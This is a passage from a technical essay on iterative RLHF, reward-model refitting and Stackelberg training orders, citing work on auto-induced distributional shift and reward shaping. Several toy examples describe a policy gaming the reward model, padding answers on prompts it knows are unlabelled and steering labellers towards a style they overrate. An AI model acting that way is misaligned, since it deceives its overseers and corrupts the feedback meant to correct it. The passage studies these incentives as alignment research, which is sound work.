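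The effective reward fits both descriptions because it favours whatever raises the policy's average score after refitting. It matches u only if the labels measure u and the developers refit on a representative sample of the outputs that earn reward.

Suppose a policy can give a careful answer, a padded one or a plain one. The careful answer is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, but the reward model detects only whether an answer looks thorough, as both careful and padded answers do. It scores each thorough-looking answer at the average worth of such answers in its training data, and each plain answer at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the KL penalty be fixed at 0.5 for a careful answer, 0.1 for a padded one and 0 for a plain one.

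Without foresight, the policy pads every answer as long as the reward for looking thorough is high. The refit then cuts that reward to zero, and the policy switches to plain answers. If every prompt is labelled, a policy with foresight writes careful answers to all of them. This earns 0.5 per prompt after the penalty and raises the average worth from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the developers label only half the prompts and the policy can tell which half. It gets the most reward by writing careful answers on the labelled prompts and padded answers on the rest. The careful answers keep the reward for looking thorough at 1, so the policy earns 0.5 on the labelled half and 0.9 on the other, an average of 0.7. The reward model overrates every padded answer, but the developers can't see this in their data, which the model fits perfectly. Foresight is still better than none in this example, but the policy's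 answers have only half of the achievable worth.

Foresight can make answers worse if the policy can influence the labellers. Suppose cautious answers are worth 3 and confident ones 2, and labellers at first rate both correctly. After three rounds of seeing mostly confident answers, they get used to the style and rate it 4. A policy optimised against the current scores keeps writing cautious answers. A policy that switches to the confident style scores 1 point less per round for three rounds and then 1 point more per round, so training favours the switch if it optimises the total score over more than six rounds. The average worth of the answers then falls from 3 to 2.

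The relaxed version of FPO largely avoids these incentives. It uses only an answer's effect on its own score, and it always moves the reward towards u, so it doesn't reward an answer for inflating other answers' scores. Lookahead FPO lacks this protection. If the labellers grow to like a confident style more, the score for that style rises from one refit to the next, and the method treats the rise as a sign that the style was underrated and adds a further bonus.

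### How training hides or reveals the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. It has an incentive to make them more predictable whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method doesn't lead the system to learn this behaviour, and revealed if it does.

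In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Each prediction is scored by its squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next step. This distorted prediction adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next step, so it lowers the total error over time if that variance is above 0.25.

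Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because each update used only the current error. Adding population-based training could produce high failure rates, even though the loss was unchanged. This method trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It compares learners at the end of each interval, so it favours those whose earlier predictions made later ones easier. In a simulated news recommender, it also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

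In these terms, standard iterative RLHF hides the incentive to steer the reward model, because each policy update treats the reward model's scores as fixed. FPO is designed to reveal some of that incentive. Developers could also reveal it by accident if they ran several training pipelines and kept the one with the highest learned reward after many rounds of retraining.

Krueger and colleagues propose a countermeasure that rotates learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from changes it made earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. They also point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences differs from creating an incentive to preserve them, because removing the incentive still lets people change their minds in response to good arguments.

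*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal definition of such incentives. It compares how the reward function evolves under a policy with how it would evolve if the system took no action. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy makes the two differ. This definition doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because a policy changes the reward function whether it leads developers to correct an error or creates one.

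The correcting effect should therefore dominate when labellers' standards are stable, the labelled outputs are representative, and the policy accounts for only the next refit. The manipulative effect becomes more likely as labellers become easier to influence, the policy gets better at predicting which outputs they will see, and training accounts for more future refits. Looking one refit ahead seems fairly safe for a chatbot whose developers label a random sample of its answers, but an agent that interacts with the same users for months is much riskier.

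### Designers who commit in advance

Designers can also move first. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the policy games the feature more as its reward weight b rises. The mean squared error in predicting quality, once the policy has responded, is

(1 − b)² + k × b⁴

The first term is the error from giving true quality too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. With k = 1, repeated refitting settles at b = 0.682, with an error of 0.318. The lowest error is 0.289, at b = 0.590. Designers who refit take the gaming in the existing data as given, whereas designers who commit to a weight in advance also count the extra gaming that a higher weight would cause. Baker's reduced bonus comes from a similar calculation.

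The commitment is hard to keep. Once the policy has adapted to a weight of 0.590, the best-fitting weight on its outputs is 0.742, which appears to cut the error to 0.258. If the developers adopt it, the policy games the feature more and the error rises to 0.370. Further refitting brings the weight back to 0.682. To keep the benefit, developers have to leave the reward unchanged even though it is miscalibrated on their own data.

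Committing to a weight helps more when refitting doesn't settle. At k = 8, full refitting alternates between two weights, with an average error of about 2.5. Giving every output the same score would give an error of only 1. The best committed weight, 0.345, has an error of 0.54.

But designers need to know how the policy will respond. If they commit to 0.590 because they believe k is 1, and k is really 0.25, the error is 0.199. Ordinary refitting would have reached an error of 0.152, because it uses data that reflects the gaming.

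### Rewards that exaggerate

The best committed reward in the one-weight model is weaker than the fitted one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, recommend the opposite for a different problem. They assume that designers can already accurately measure what a user wants, but that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a biased reference policy. Designers can offset this bias by exaggerating the user's preferences in the reward.

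In their example, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designers use these values as the reward with β = 1, the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If they use rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the policy gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and average utility rises to 1.69.

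With only two possible answers, this is equivalent to cutting β to a third. The exaggerated reward lets the policy move further from the reference, increasing its KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.0. A very large reward would make the policy give the neutral answer almost every time, but it would also allow just as much movement towards any output that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict rewards to between 0 and a maximum B.

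Within these limits, the best reward has only two levels. The exponential tilt multiplies an output's weight by exp(r/β), so the designers can choose any multiplier between 1 and exp(B/β). Giving an output more weight raises average u exactly when the output is better than the policy's current average. The designers should therefore give B to every output above the average and 0 to every output below it. The threshold must equal the average u of the finished policy, which itself depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that exactly one threshold for each prompt meets this condition, and they estimate it from a sample of the reference policy's outputs.

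For the toy summariser with β = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 1.96 if the designers know u. Only the concise summary is rewarded, and average u is 1.96, compared with 1.71 if they use u directly as the reward. Most of this gain comes from the larger range of rewards, since doubling every value of u, which also gives a top score of 4, raises average u to 1.95.

The method becomes dangerous when the designers' measure is wrong. If they apply it to the toy summariser's learned reward, the threshold is 2.47. Only the padded summary, which scores 3, then receives any reward, and the policy writes it 74% of the time. The average learned reward rises from 2.00 to 2.47, but average u falls from 1.48 to 0.62. Limiting the size of the reward can't prevent this when the reward model gives a bad output the highest score.

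In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve, because a small error near the threshold could otherwise switch an output's reward from nothing to the maximum. They tested this version on two existing methods, reward-guided search and controlled decoding, which steer a language model as it writes, without retraining it. The table gives average learned rewards for Qwen3-8B on questions from a Reddit-based dataset, where the unsteered model scored 2.95.

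| Reward used for steering | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth threshold at the sample average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Smooth threshold at the estimated optimum | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The choice of threshold seems to matter, since the estimated optimum scored higher than the sample average with both methods. But the same reward model provided both the steering signal and the scores, so the scores don't establish that the answers were better.

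GPT-4's ratings offer a more independent check. On average, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as better than or equal to those from the unmodified reward in 66.8% of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, two equally good methods would each score 66.7% if a third of the comparisons were ties. Without separate figures for wins and ties, the result is compatible with anything from no improvement to a substantial one.

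### Which side should lead

Putting the policy first relies on the labellers, because the policy's reward after refitting is only as accurate as their verdicts. This order can help a great deal when the reward model is too simple but the verdicts are sound. Putting the designers first relies on their knowledge of the policy and of u. They can then prevent cycles and offset a known bias, but a threshold reward amplifies mistakes in their measure of u.

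Few experiments compare the two orders directly. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, using simulated robots that learned to move by imitating an expert. Their policy-first algorithm trained the reward model almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour, then updated the policy a little. Their reward-first algorithm changed the reward more cautiously, using behaviour from every policy so far.

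Both algorithms came close to the expert's performance on most tasks, but which one adapted faster depended on what changed. Sikchi and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to hop forwards, then switched to demonstrations of hopping backwards. The policy-first algorithm adapted faster, because the reward-first algorithm had to unlearn comparisons from the robot's past behaviour. When the researchers instead made the robot 20% heavier, the reward-first algorithm adapted faster, because its reward already covered a wider range of behaviour.

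By analogy, developers who often revise their labelling guidelines might prefer fresh data, while those with stable guidelines could benefit from keeping old data. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about anticipation. To save computation, both algorithms left out the derivative of the follower's response, which contains the steering term. They differed in how quickly each side adapted and in which data trained the reward, so the results can't show which side would make better use of foresight.

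A method called "Stackelberg" may use either order, and it may not have a reward model as a player. In Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, both players are policies, and the second is meant to improve on the first one's answer.
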